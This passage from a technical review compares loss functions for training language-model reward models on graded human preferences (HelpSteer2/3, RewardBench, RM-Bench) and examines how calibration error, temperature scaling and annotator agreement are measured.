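Meta's removal of similar pairs may have contributed, since it left only pairs whose winner was rated "better" or "significantly better". Under the earlier large-margin scheme, all of these pairs would have had a margin of 2 or 3. A margin that is nearly constant gives the model almost no information about the strength of each preference. Meta still used the ratings to decide which pairs entered training.

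### The scaled loss on HelpSteer2

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on their 6,766 HelpSteer2 pairs. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The overall score is the average across four categories. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, Chat-Hard pairs a great response with a good one, Safety pairs refusing an unsafe request with complying, and Reasoning pairs correct with incorrect mathematics and code.

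They ran the comparison twice. The first set of reward models started from the ordinary chat model, and the second from a model they had already trained by regression to predict annotators' helpfulness scores for single responses.

| Starting point | Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Chat model | Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
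| Chat model | Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Regression model | Plain | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 | 92.7 |
| Regression model | Margin | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Regression model | Scaled | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss beat the plain loss by 1.2 points from the first starting point and by 1.0 from the second. The margin loss tied with the plain loss from the first starting point and beat it by 0.3 from the second. Changing the starting point while keeping the plain loss also added 1.2 points, as much as the largest gain from changing the loss.

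The two reward models tied at 91.5 overall, but their scores in individual categories differed widely. When training started from the chat model, the model trained with the margin loss scored 4.1 points higher on Safety than the one trained with the plain loss, and 3.1 points lower on Reasoning. The two evidently order many responses differently, and policies trained against them could behave differently too.

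Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, trying three values. In the first comparison, the plain loss did best at the highest value and the other two at the middle one, so the plain loss might have scored better at a rate higher than any they tried. In the second comparison, all three losses did best at the lowest value, so different learning rates cannot explain the scaled loss's lead there.

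The scaled loss probably does not simply take larger steps, even though it multiplies each pair's loss by up to 3. Wang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which largely cancels any constant multiplier. The remaining difference is how much weight each pair gets relative to the others.

How they chose checkpoints adds uncertainty. For each run, they tested the final checkpoint and the three with the lowest validation loss, then reported whichever scored highest on RewardBench. With three learning rates, each figure in the table could be the best of up to twelve scores on the test itself. They did this for every loss, so it does not systematically help any of them, but it inflates the scores and favours lucky runs.

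Wang and colleagues retrained their scaled model after learning that 42 of their prompts shared phrases with RewardBench prompts. Without those prompts, less than half a per cent of the total, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Each overall score also has a standard error of about half a point because the number of test pairs is limited. The margin loss's 0.3-point lead therefore means little. The scaled loss's lead of 1.0 to 1.2 points is more persuasive, particularly as it appeared from both starting points, but both comparisons used the same training pairs and the same test.

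Wang and colleagues attribute the result to more effective use of strength ratings. Their annotation guidelines suggest a more specific mechanism. Annotators were to choose "slightly better" only when the responses were equally correct and followed instructions equally well, so these votes reflect clarity, formatting or personal taste. If everything else was equal, annotators were to prefer the shorter answer. They were to choose "much better" in cases such as a correct answer against an incorrect one.

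Slight preferences make up about 43% of the training pairs, but the scaled loss cuts their share of the total weight to between 20% and 27%, depending on how the remaining pairs divide between weights of 2 and 3. This shifts training away from style and towards correctness, a milder version of what Meta did by discarding close pairs.

The results partly fit this explanation. Scores on Chat-Hard, which includes pairs where the worse response looks attractive on the surface, improved by 3.2 and 2.8 points in the two comparisons. Scores on Reasoning should also have improved, since it tests correctness directly. They rose by 1.3 points from the regression model but fell by 1.9 from the chat model.

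In 2025, Wang and colleagues used the scaled loss for the larger HelpSteer3 dataset, citing the 2024 result as evidence that it worked better than the plain and margin losses. In the same paper, they rejected RewardBench, the benchmark behind that result, as no longer relevant for the strongest reward models, because leading models already scored above 95% and the benchmark has flaws a reward model can exploit. In its mathematics problems, for example, the correct answer appears in a typeset box and the incorrect one after "# Answer", so a model can score well by recognising the format. GPT-4 also chose the winners in part of Chat-Hard, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. These flaws make the 2024 category scores less trustworthy, including the Reasoning scores that fit the explanation poorly.

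They switched to RM-Bench, which creates incorrect responses by inserting errors, sometimes as small as one word, into responses from a single strong model. The incorrect response is longer or more elaborately formatted in hard pairs, and the correct one is in easy pairs. With the same base model and the scaled loss throughout, RM-Bench accuracy ranged from 73.5% after training on HelpSteer3's code pairs alone to 82.4% after training on its multilingual pairs alone. Accuracy varied far more with the choice of data here than with the choice of loss in 2024, though the two ranges come from different tests.

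### Six losses on three base models

Afsharrad and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in 2026. They trained 36 reward models, using every combination of three base models (an 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Zephyr), two datasets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) and six losses. Three of the losses were the older methods: margins, weights and fixed soft labels. The other three were ordinal losses with learned cut-points. One had symmetric cut-points and one had asymmetric ones. The third, the all-threshold loss, adds a penalty for every cut-point where the reward difference falls on the wrong side.

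The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, then RM-Bench, for the three older losses and the symmetric ordinal loss. The last row gives the simple averages over the six combinations.

| Data | Base model | Margin | Scaled | Fixed soft labels | Symmetric ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 / 65.7 | 75.7 / 62.1 | 72.2 / 58.8 | 84.3 / 65.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 74.9 / 60.7 | 80.0 / 63.0 | 69.4 / 53.5 | 77.9 / 64.7 |
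| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8 / 62.5 | 78.1 / 60.5 | 80.7 / 62.7 | 76.8 / 63.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.1 / 67.3 | 80.5 / 67.1 | 80.7 / 67.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 72.7 / 62.0 | 75.6 / 58.4 | 69.9 / 58.3 | 74.9 / 60.1 |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 70.7 / 60.9 | 73.0 / 60.7 | 70.0 / 58.7 | 76.4 / 61.5 |
| *Mean* | | *75.4 / 62.8* | *76.8 / 62.0* | *73.8 / 59.9* | *78.5 / 63.8* |

The ranking of the three older losses depends on the base model and the training data. When Llama is trained on HelpSteer2, margins score highest on RewardBench and fixed soft labels score lowest. With Zephyr, the order is exactly reversed. It also reverses when Llama is trained on HelpSteer3 instead. A developer who tests these losses on one base model therefore learns little about which to use on another.

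Which loss does better also depends on the benchmark. With the same trained models, the scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six combinations on RewardBench, in line with the 2024 result, but in only two on RM-Bench.

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that their symmetric ordinal loss is the most effective method, outperforming older methods by 2–5% on average. The RewardBench means support this, with leads of 3.1 points over margins, 1.8 over the scaled loss and 4.7 over fixed soft labels. On RM-Bench the leads over margins and fixed soft labels are smaller, at 1.0 and 3.9 points, and the lead over the scaled loss is again 1.8. On RewardBench the symmetric loss beat margins in five of the six combinations and tied in the other, but it beat the scaled loss in only three. On RM-Bench it beat the scaled loss in all six and margins in four.

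These tables don't include plain Bradley-Terry, so they can show that one way of using strength ratings works better than another, but not that any of them works better than ignoring the ratings. The symmetric loss could lead the table because it extracts something useful from the ratings, or because the older methods do worse than plain Bradley-Terry would have.

The paper does include one direct comparison, in its error analysis. Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama on HelpSteer2 with hard labels and with the symmetric ordinal loss, then counted each model's errors on RewardBench. The hard-label model made 433 errors and the ordinal model made 282, or 35% fewer. The ordinal model's errors also had smaller reward gaps.

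A reduction of that size would be far larger than anything Meta or Wang and colleagues found. But the count of 282 mistakes does not match the accuracy table. It corresponds to 90.6% accuracy over 2,985 pairs. For the same base model and data, the symmetric loss scored 94.1% on Chat, 72.8% on the harder chat pairs, 89.7% on Safety and 80.4% on Reasoning. Given the sizes of RewardBench's categories and the extra weight it gives to mathematics, those scores imply a minimum of nearly 400 mistakes. The count may come from a different checkpoint or scoring method. Either way, one pair of runs on one base model is weak evidence for a general claim about graded labels.

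### How large is the noise?

All 36 reward models used the same random seed, so there are no repeated runs for calculating error bars. Three other comparisons in the paper suggest how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to the loss.

Two of the three base models are closely related, since Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. With the same data and loss, their RewardBench averages typically differ by one to two points, but in one case, fixed soft labels on HelpSteer2, they differ by 11.3 points. Nothing in the theory of soft labels predicts that the method should fail on one of these models and score highest in the table on the other, so a training run that went badly is a more likely cause.

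The second indication comes from an experiment on annotation errors, in which Afsharrad and colleagues moved a proportion of the HelpSteer2 grades one step up or down at random, then trained Llama with the symmetric ordinal loss. The table also includes their tests with completely random grades.

| Share of labels changed | One step up or down | Random grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
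| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

In the first column, accuracy falls by 3.5 points and then recovers completely when every label has moved. More corruption should not improve a reward model, so most of this change is probably chance variation between runs. Every run used the same seed, but altering the labels also changes how training proceeds. The five scores span 3.8 points and have a standard deviation of about 1.5.

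Most individual gaps in the main table look unremarkable by this measure. The symmetric loss's RewardBench advantage over the best of the three older losses ranges from −3.9 to +4.1 points and is positive in three of six combinations. This comparison is demanding because the best of three runs benefits from luck. Averages over the six combinations are more reliable than single gaps, and the symmetric loss does better on them. Chance alone would rarely produce its average lead of 3.1 points over the margin loss on RewardBench, where it never trails, or its lead over the scaled loss in all six combinations on RM-Bench. Its average RewardBench lead over the scaled loss is much less secure, because it shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.4 when one combination, Llama on HelpSteer2, is left out.

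Category scores vary even more than averages. Afsharrad and colleagues give two sets of RM-Bench results for the symmetric loss on Llama with unaltered HelpSteer2 labels, one in the main comparison and one alongside the noise experiment, which used shorter training. The totals are almost identical, at 65.1% and 65.4%, but the scores on hard pairs differ by nearly seven points, at 48.7% and 41.8%.

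The third indication is the difference in accuracy among the ordinal losses. The symmetric and asymmetric versions differ only in whether the model learns three cut-points or six, but the symmetric version's mean on RewardBench was 3.4 points higher, about twice its lead over the scaled loss. The asymmetric and all-threshold versions averaged 75.1% and 75.3%, roughly level with margins and below the scaled loss. Learning cut-points is therefore not enough to explain why the best ordinal loss did well. Afsharrad and colleagues reasonably take the result as support for their assumption that annotators grade both directions alike, but they also tried three new losses and emphasised the best one.

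### Were the older losses at their best?

In the random-grade column, the symmetric loss scored 75.7% when half the labels were random, the same as the scaled loss scored on Llama with clean labels. With three-quarters of the labels random, it scored 72.2%, the same as fixed soft labels on clean data. It is hard to believe that switching from the symmetric loss to the scaled loss would by itself lower accuracy as much as replacing half the annotations with noise, particularly because the plain, margin and scaled losses finished within 1.2 points of one another from each starting point in the 2024 experiment. The older losses may have trained poorly in this setting.

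Several features of the experiment could have put the older methods at a disadvantage. Afsharrad and colleagues searched for good learning rates and batch sizes in general, but for the ordinal losses they also chose a learning rate for the cut-points and adjusted the penalty on the cut-points separately for each base model and dataset. They describe no similar search over the size of the margins, the weights or the probabilities in the soft labels. Those numbers define the older methods, so leaving them untuned could easily have lowered their accuracy by a point or two.

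Training length may also matter. The 36 models trained for eight passes over the data, whereas Wang and colleagues stopped after one to avoid overfitting. Afsharrad and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which gives some protection against overfitting and is sounder than selecting on the benchmark. But a training recipe that suits the ordinal loss may not suit the others.

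The losses may also have differed in how much of the data they could use. The HelpSteer2 training and test sets in this experiment total 9,125 pairs, which is the full collection, including the 22% that are ties (an overall grade of zero). Wang and colleagues had dropped the ties before training. An ordinal loss has a middle band for ties and trains the model to give the two responses similar scores. The scaled loss gives ties no weight, and a margin loss can't use them because neither response is preferred. If the ties stayed in, the ordinal losses used about a fifth more of the dataset than the others, even though every method nominally had the same pairs.

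The experiment with shifted grades may be the most direct evidence on the value of grading. It moved every label one step up or down. Half of the "slightly better" labels became "better" and the other half became ties, which erased the direction of the preference. Every "better" label became either "slightly better" or "much better". Accuracy was still 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with the original grades.

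Afsharrad and colleagues interpret this as robustness, and suggest that the learned cut-points absorb systematic errors by annotators. But the shifts were equally likely to go up or down, so they introduced systematic error only at the ends of the scale. A simpler interpretation is that RewardBench accuracy depends mostly on whether the training labels show which response won and roughly how clear the win was, and very little on the exact grade. The shifts preserved some information about preference strength, because a strong preference could never turn into a tie. A run with hard labels under otherwise identical conditions would show how much that remaining information contributed to accuracy.

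## Calibration error

To test whether graded supervision improves calibration, researchers mainly use expected calibration error, the Brier score and log loss. Unlike ranking accuracy, each compares the probabilities that a reward model implies with what people chose.

### How the measures work

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares predictions with outcomes in groups. The evaluator converts each reward difference into a probability with the logistic function, sorts the pairs into bins by that probability, and computes

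$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|f_b - c_b\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, n is the total number of pairs, c_b is the average predicted probability in the bin, and f_b is the fraction of pairs in the bin for which the predicted preference was correct. In this invented example, a reward model scores 1,000 pairs and one annotator judges each pair. Each prediction is the probability that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response.

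| Predicted probability | Pairs | Average prediction | Annotator agreed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.14, or 0.098. The model is overconfident in every bin, by about ten percentage points on average.

Measured calibration error depends on the order in which the evaluator lists the two responses. If the annotator's choice always comes first, every outcome is a win for the first response, and even a perfectly calibrated model looks underconfident. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by counting every pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels.

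A reward model can have a low ECE without being useful. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 0.5 for every pair. If each pair is counted in both orders, the first response is preferred exactly half the time, so the ECE is zero. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin, and ECE depends on where the bin boundaries are.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Log loss is the average of −log(probability given to the actual outcome), which is also what training on hard labels minimises. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693. Lower is better for both, but both also improve when a model gets better at telling clear pairs from close ones, so a lower score doesn't prove better calibration. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily.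 If a model gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 0.01, that pair adds 4.6 to the log loss before averaging, while no pair can add more than 1 to the Brier score.

### Which human judgement to test against

Measured calibration error also depends on whether the evaluator compares predictions with one annotator's choice, a majority label or a vote share. Suppose 75% of people prefer A on every pair in a test set, and the reward model correctly predicts 0.75. Individual annotators choose A 75% of the time, so the model looks calibrated. The majority of a three-person panel chooses A 84% of the time, so the same model looks underconfident by nine points against majority labels. A model that had learned to predict 0.84 would look calibrated against majority labels but be overconfident about individual choices.

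Vote shares allow a stricter test because they give a target for each pair. Suppose half the pairs split 90–10, the other half split 60–40, and the model predicts 0.75 for all of them. Single choices average 0.75 across the bin, so the ECE is zero, but the model is off by 0.15 from the true share on every pair. Halpern and colleagues test their models against vote shares using the mean squared difference between predicted and observed preference fractions, which they also call the Brier score.

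Small panels add noise to this measure. With p = 0.75 and five voters, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of 0.75 × 0.25 / 5, or 0.0375. With one voter, it is 0.1875. Scores from panels of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

In many pairs from benchmarks such as RewardBench, the winner is determined by how the pair was constructed rather than by counting votes. ECE on such a benchmark measures how well a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy in picking that winner. A model that perfectly predicted how human opinion divides could therefore still have a high ECE.

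### Temperature scaling

Much of the error these measures detect comes from the scale of the rewards. Temperature scaling corrects the scale after training by dividing all rewards by one constant T, so the implied probability becomes σ(D/T). The evaluator chooses the T that minimises log loss on one set of held-out pairs, then measures calibration on another.

In the example above, the best T is about 1.9. If every pair in a bin has that bin's average prediction, the three predictions become 0.53, 0.61 and 0.78, and the ECE drops from 0.098 to below 0.01. Ranking accuracy and best-of-n selections do not change.

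Any claim that graded labels improve calibration needs temperature scaling as a control. The evaluator fits a separate temperature T for the hard-label model and the graded model, then compares the rescaled models. If the graded model's advantage disappears, the grades had mainly set the scale of the rewards, which fitting T on a few hundred held-out comparisons could have done more easily. If the advantage remains, the graded model has learned more about which pairs are close and which are clear. A single constant cannot supply that information or correct a model that is overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others.

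### Liu and colleagues' simulated population

The most controlled comparison of label types comes from Liu and colleagues in 2024, who used simulated preferences. They took a public dataset of 77,016 pairs that had only hard labels, scored the responses with a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset, and treated that model's implied probability as the true p for each pair.

The large model's raw scores implied near-certainty on most pairs, which did not look like human opinion. Liu and colleagues therefore divided the score differences by a temperature of 20/3, chosen by eye so that the most common probabilities fell between about 0.6 and 0.7. They based this on the many weak preferences in HelpSteer2 and in UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. A pair with p = 0.65 after the division had an implied probability of 0.98 before it. The "true" preferences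 in this experiment therefore depend on the researchers' choice of temperature.

From each p they produced four kinds of label. For a pair with p = 0.65, the procedure works like this:

| Label type | Label for the pair |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.65 |
| Five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1) | 0.5 or 0.8, each half the time |
| Three levels (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 in 70% of draws, 1 in 30% |
| Binary (0, 1) | 1 in 65% of draws, 0 in 35% |

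All four types average 0.65, so they meet the unbiasedness condition by construction. Liu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on each type, with five runs per combination and 1,024 held-out pairs per run. They measured accuracy on the held-out pairs and on RewardBench, as well as cross-entropy, which is log loss with the simulated p as a soft label.

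| Base model | Labels | Cross-entropy | Held-out accuracy | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Exact | 0.5711 | 93.8% | 81.9% |
| Llama | Five levels | 0.5714 | 93.7% | 81.0% |
| Llama | Three levels | 0.5715 | 93.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama | Binary | 0.5736 | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemma | Exact | 0.5698 | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemma | Five levels | 0.5704 | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Gemma | Three levels | 0.5704 | 93.8% | 85.8% |
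| Gemma | Binary | 0.5709 | 93.7% | 82.4% |

Moving from binary to exact labels lowers cross-entropy by 0.0025 for Llama and 0.0011 for Gemma. The standard deviation between runs is about 0.002 for both. If the runs are independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.0014 for Llama and 0.0012 for Gemma, so chance could explain either result. The averages do follow the order the theory predicts. If Liu and colleagues used the same held-out pairs for all four label types within a run, the differences are more reliable than these standard errors suggest.

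The effect is small in any case. Cross-entropy cannot reach zero here because the simulated people disagree. A typical error of e in the predicted probability raises it above its minimum by roughly e²/(2p(1 − p)), where p is the true probability. For p near 0.7, an extra 0.0025 corresponds to an error of about three percentage points if the model trained on exact labels is perfect. If that model already has some error, the same 0.0025 corresponds to a smaller increase in error.

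We should expect this, because unbiased binary labels and graded labels have the same calibrated optimum. With tens of thousands of pairs, the noise in individual votes had mostly averaged out.

The gain in RewardBench accuracy is much larger, at 5.3 points for Llama and 4.6 for Gemma, and well outside the variation between runs. Graded labels improved these models' ranking of unfamiliar pairs far more than their probabilities on familiar ones. Liu and colleagues did not measure cross-entropy on RewardBench, so calibration may also have improved there.

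The labels in the binary runs were very noisy, with roughly a quarter naming the lower-scoring response as the winner. This follows from the temperature, which Liu and colleagues set so that about half the pairs would be ties under the three-level scheme. The chance of a tie is 2(1 − p), so 1 − p averages about 0.25. They also chose the learning rate and batch size by cross-entropy with exact labels, then used the same values for every label type. The temperature and the tuning both favour graded labels. So does using the large model as annotator, because its exact labels can pass on more of what it learned in training.

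### What ties do to the scale

In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues took 32,768 pairs labelled under the three-level scheme and varied the share of ties. This produced far larger changes in cross-entropy.

| Share of ties | Llama cross-entropy | Llama RewardBench | Gemma cross-entropy | Gemma RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 76.6% | 6.48 | 83.2% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 76.7% | 0.60 | 84.9% |
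| 50% | 0.42 | 75.5% | 0.58 | 82.8% |
| 75% | 0.53 | 77.5% | 0.61 | 82.4% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% |

Without ties, Gemma ranked 93.6% of the held-out pairs correctly, but its cross-entropy was about nine times that of a model that predicts 0.5 for everything. According to the paper's appendix, this happened because the large model's p for the dataset's original winner was never below 0.5. In that range, the sampling procedure produces only ties and wins for the original winner, so removing the ties leaves only labels of 1, and the reward differences have no finite optimum.

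The 0% condition therefore resembles a project that discards ties and keeps only majority winners. It does not represent ordinary hard labels from individual people, about a quarter of which would disagree with the majority in this simulated population. A cross-entropy of 6.48 implies an average reward difference of about 25. Dividing all of Gemma's rewards by a little over 20 would bring the typical prediction back to around 75% without collecting any ties.

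The average label falls as ties are added, from 0.875 with 25% ties to 0.75 with 50% and 0.625 with 75%. The full simulated population averages about 0.75, so the model should be best calibrated with 50% ties, and Gemma's cross-entropy is lowest there.

Llama's error is lowest at 25%, but that value, 0.33, is suspiciously low. No Llama model scored below 0.57 in the first experiment, and with p averaging 0.75, the simulated people disagree so often that even a perfect model could not get below about 0.35. Liu and colleagues probably scored the Llama models here against other labels, perhaps the dataset's original hard labels. Llama's fall from 1.04 to 0.33 still shows that ties reduced extreme rewards, but its figures are not comparable with Gemma's or with those from the first experiment.

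RewardBench accuracy barely changed between 0% and 75% ties, although at 75% only 8,192 pairs had a winner. In these runs, the ties corrected the scale of the rewards and left the ranking mostly unchanged. Temperature scaling does the same, but Liu and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

### Soft labels from GPT-4 ratings

A test closer to normal practice comes from Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*. Despite its name, the method uses soft labels and not a margin loss. If two responses have ratings that differ by m, the label for the better one is

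$$q = \sigma(\gamma m)$$

With γ = 0.5, for example, a two-point difference gives a label of 0.73 and a four-point difference gives 0.88. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback and chose γ by validation accuracy. No step in this procedure makes the labels match how often people prefer one response to the other.

Kim and colleagues analysed the calibration of policies trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. A DPO policy still implies a reward for each response, which depends on how much more likely the policy is to produce it than the starting model was. They trained one 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with hard labels and another with soft labels, then measured ECE on pairs that RewardBench takes from earlier preference datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

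The hard-label model was overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. Kim and colleagues report that the soft-label model had a much lower ECE, though they show the comparison in a diagram and give no numbers in the text. A single temperature cannot correct errors in both directions, so the mixed pattern suggests that soft labels did more than shrink the rewards.

But the soft-label model also ranked these pairs more accurately (67.7% against 58.3%). A model that ranks only 58% of pairs correctly should rarely be confident about any of them, and the nine-point improvement in accuracy could lower the ECE by itself. The comparison also uses only one model of each kind. Kim and colleagues trained ordinary reward models with both types of label but did not include them in the calibration analysis.

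With hard labels, the reward differences on validation pairs grew gradually during the first two passes over the training data and then rose sharply in the third. With soft labels, they stayed moderate, as the theory predicts for repeated training on the same pairs.

Any soft label below 1 restrains the rewards in this way, even if it is the same for every pair, as in label smoothing. Such uniform labels carry no information about the strength of preference. Kim and colleagues trained DPO models with smoothing of 0.1 and 0.2, but compared them with the other models on response quality, not calibration. The better calibration could therefore come from the grades or just from using labels below 1.

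### The 87% reduction in error margins

Afsharrad and colleagues claim that their symmetric ordinal loss produces much better calibrated models than plain Bradley-Terry with hard labels. Their evidence is the error margin on RewardBench, which is the difference in reward when a model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. The mean error margin was 3.827 for the hard-label model and 0.501 for the ordinal model, a reduction of 87%. The hard-label model's largest errors reached about 20, while none of the ordinal model's exceeded about 2.5.

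These margins are in raw reward units, which mean different things in the two models. The ordinal loss includes a penalty on the cut-points that also limits the rewards, while plain Bradley-Terry has no such penalty. In a related run on HelpSteer3, Afsharrad and colleagues found that validation rewards settled at about 0 to 2 for chosen responses and −1 to −2 for rejected ones. When they removed the penalty, the rewards kept growing.

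A difference in reward scale could explain much of the gap between the two models' error margins. The hard-label model's mean error margin is about 7.6 times the ordinal model's (3.827 against 0.501). Dividing all of the hard-label model's rewards by 7.6 would make the means equal without correcting any of its 433 mistakes. Its largest error would fall from 20 to about 2.6, almost the same as the ordinal model's. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the two distributions as fundamentally different in shape, but the largest errors are about equally extreme relative to their means.

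Scale does affect calibration if a developer uses the probabilities without rescaling them. An error margin of 3.8 means the hard-label model gave the wrong response a 98% chance of being preferred. A margin of 0.5 corresponds to about 62%, ignoring the ordinal model's tie band. But if the ordinal model's margins were equally small on the pairs it ranked correctly, it would be underconfident, because it was right about 90% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues don't report those margins. Comparing each model's average margin on mistakes with its average on correct pairs would remove the effect of scale.

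### Can cut-points be added afterwards?

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether developers could get the benefits of ordinal training by fitting cut-points to an existing reward model. They trained Llama on HelpSteer2 for five passes with margins, weights and fixed soft labels. They then froze each model, fitted six cut-points to its reward differences on the training pairs, and used the cut-points to predict the grades of 448 new pairs on the scale from −3 to 3.

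The last row of the table is an estimate for a rule that calls every pair a tie. It assumes that the new pairs resemble HelpSteer2 as a whole, in which about 22% of pairs are ties and about a third are slight preferences.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ordinal, cut-points learned in training | 1.060 | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Fixed soft labels, cut-points added | 1.725 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
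| Margin loss, cut-points added | 2.181 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Scaled loss, cut-points added | 2.667 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| *Always predicting a tie* | *1.2 to 1.7* | *22%* | *55%* |

The ordinal model is clearly the best, and it does better than always predicting a tie, so it must have learned something about preference strength that carries over to new pairs. Each method was run only once and there were only 448 test pairs, but the gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of test pairs.

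The three older methods did worse than the constant guess on every measure. Well-chosen cut-points should prevent this, since a very wide tie band would match the constant guess, so the cut-points evidently transferred badly. One likely reason is that Afsharrad and colleagues fitted them to pairs the models had already trained on. The margin model's mean absolute error was 0.994 on those pairs and 2.181 on new ones. Temperature scaling uses held-out pairs to avoid this problem, and a fair test of added cut-points should too.

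The experiment shows that joint training predicts grades better than cut-points fitted in this particular way. Grades may still be recoverable from an ordinary reward model, especially as the experiment leaves out plain Bradley-Terry. It also tests predicted strength, not calibration in the usual sense.

### Public reward models

The available calibration figures for public reward models provide little evidence about graded supervision. *Calibrated Preference Learning* measures the calibration of Bradley-Terry models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt in that benchmark has one correct response and three incorrect ones. It converts a model's four scores into probabilities that each response is the correct one, sorts the probabilities for all prompts into ten bins, and calculates the expected calibration error (ECE).

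Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting responses that miss the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that in the last two, a small slip can make a whole answer wrong, so a model's confidence is a weaker guide to whether the answer is correct. The analysis does not separate models by the type of label they learned from, and the models also differ in size, base model and data.

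These figures may also have been computed with the wrong formula. The Bradley-Terry model extends to four responses by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, but the formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the raw scores. With that formula, negative scores can produce negative "probabilities", and adding a constant to every score changes the result. This may be only a slip in notation, since elsewhere the paper describes exponentiating the scores first.

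The lowest ECE reported for a graded method comes from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which trains 32-billion-parameter models to give probabilities for different levels of quality. On RewardBench, the ECE was 26.7% for the baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B, 10.6% for the ordinal reward model and 5.2% for a version with further tuning. Their accuracies were 69.6%, 81.0% and 90.9%, respectively. The table has no hard-label model trained on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from grading and how much from reward training in general. The researchers also grouped the scores into bad, normal and good before calculating the ECE, which makes their figures hard to compare with those for pairwise preferences.

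### The missing measurements

None of these studies reports calibration error for a reward model trained with a margin loss. The closest evidence is that Meta's reward scores form two clusters, but this does not show how much margins inflate the implied probabilities. A developer could check this cheaply by training the same model with and without a margin, fitting a temperature to each, and comparing both models' probabilities with new human choices.

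None of these studies measures calibration for reward models trained on hard labels and on vote shares from the same human annotators. Liu and colleagues come closest, but their population is simulated. MultiPref's four annotations per pair would be enough to train one model on the separate votes, another on the majority and a third on the vote share. A fair test would require votes from people whose judgements were not used in the training labels.

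## Agreement with annotators the model has not seen

If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, a reward model that scores A higher agrees with 60% of them. This is the agreement ceiling for the pair, the highest agreement any model can reach by ranking the two responses. Two models can both reach it while assigning different probabilities to a person preferring A. If one assigns 0.95 and the other 0.60, only the second matches the split. Over many individual votes on this pair, the first has an average log loss of 1.23 and the second 0.67.

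A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Two people drawn at random choose the same response with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.52 here. This gives a way to bound the ceiling for a whole dataset. If two random annotators agree on a fraction a of the pairs, then

$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{a - 1/2}{2}}$$

With a = 0.65, the ceiling is between 65% and 77%, so a reward model that matches 66% of individual votes might have almost nothing or quite a lot left to learn about the ranking.

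Small panels inflate a simpler estimate, the majority's average share of the votes. Halpern and colleagues report averages of 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 84% for a set of Reddit summaries with about 7.6 votes per pair. If people chose at random, the larger side would still average 75% of the votes on a panel of three, 69% on a panel of four and 66% on a panel of seven. Only the Reddit figure is clearly above chance. The MultiPref figure is below chance, probably because of ties, which make up about 26% of its annotations according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Comparing each panel with a vote left out of it gives a sounder estimate.

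### Held-out pairs, votes and people

Most evaluations hold out pairs, so the model sees new prompts and responses, but these were judged by the same pool of annotators that labelled the training data. This tests whether the model generalises to new text.

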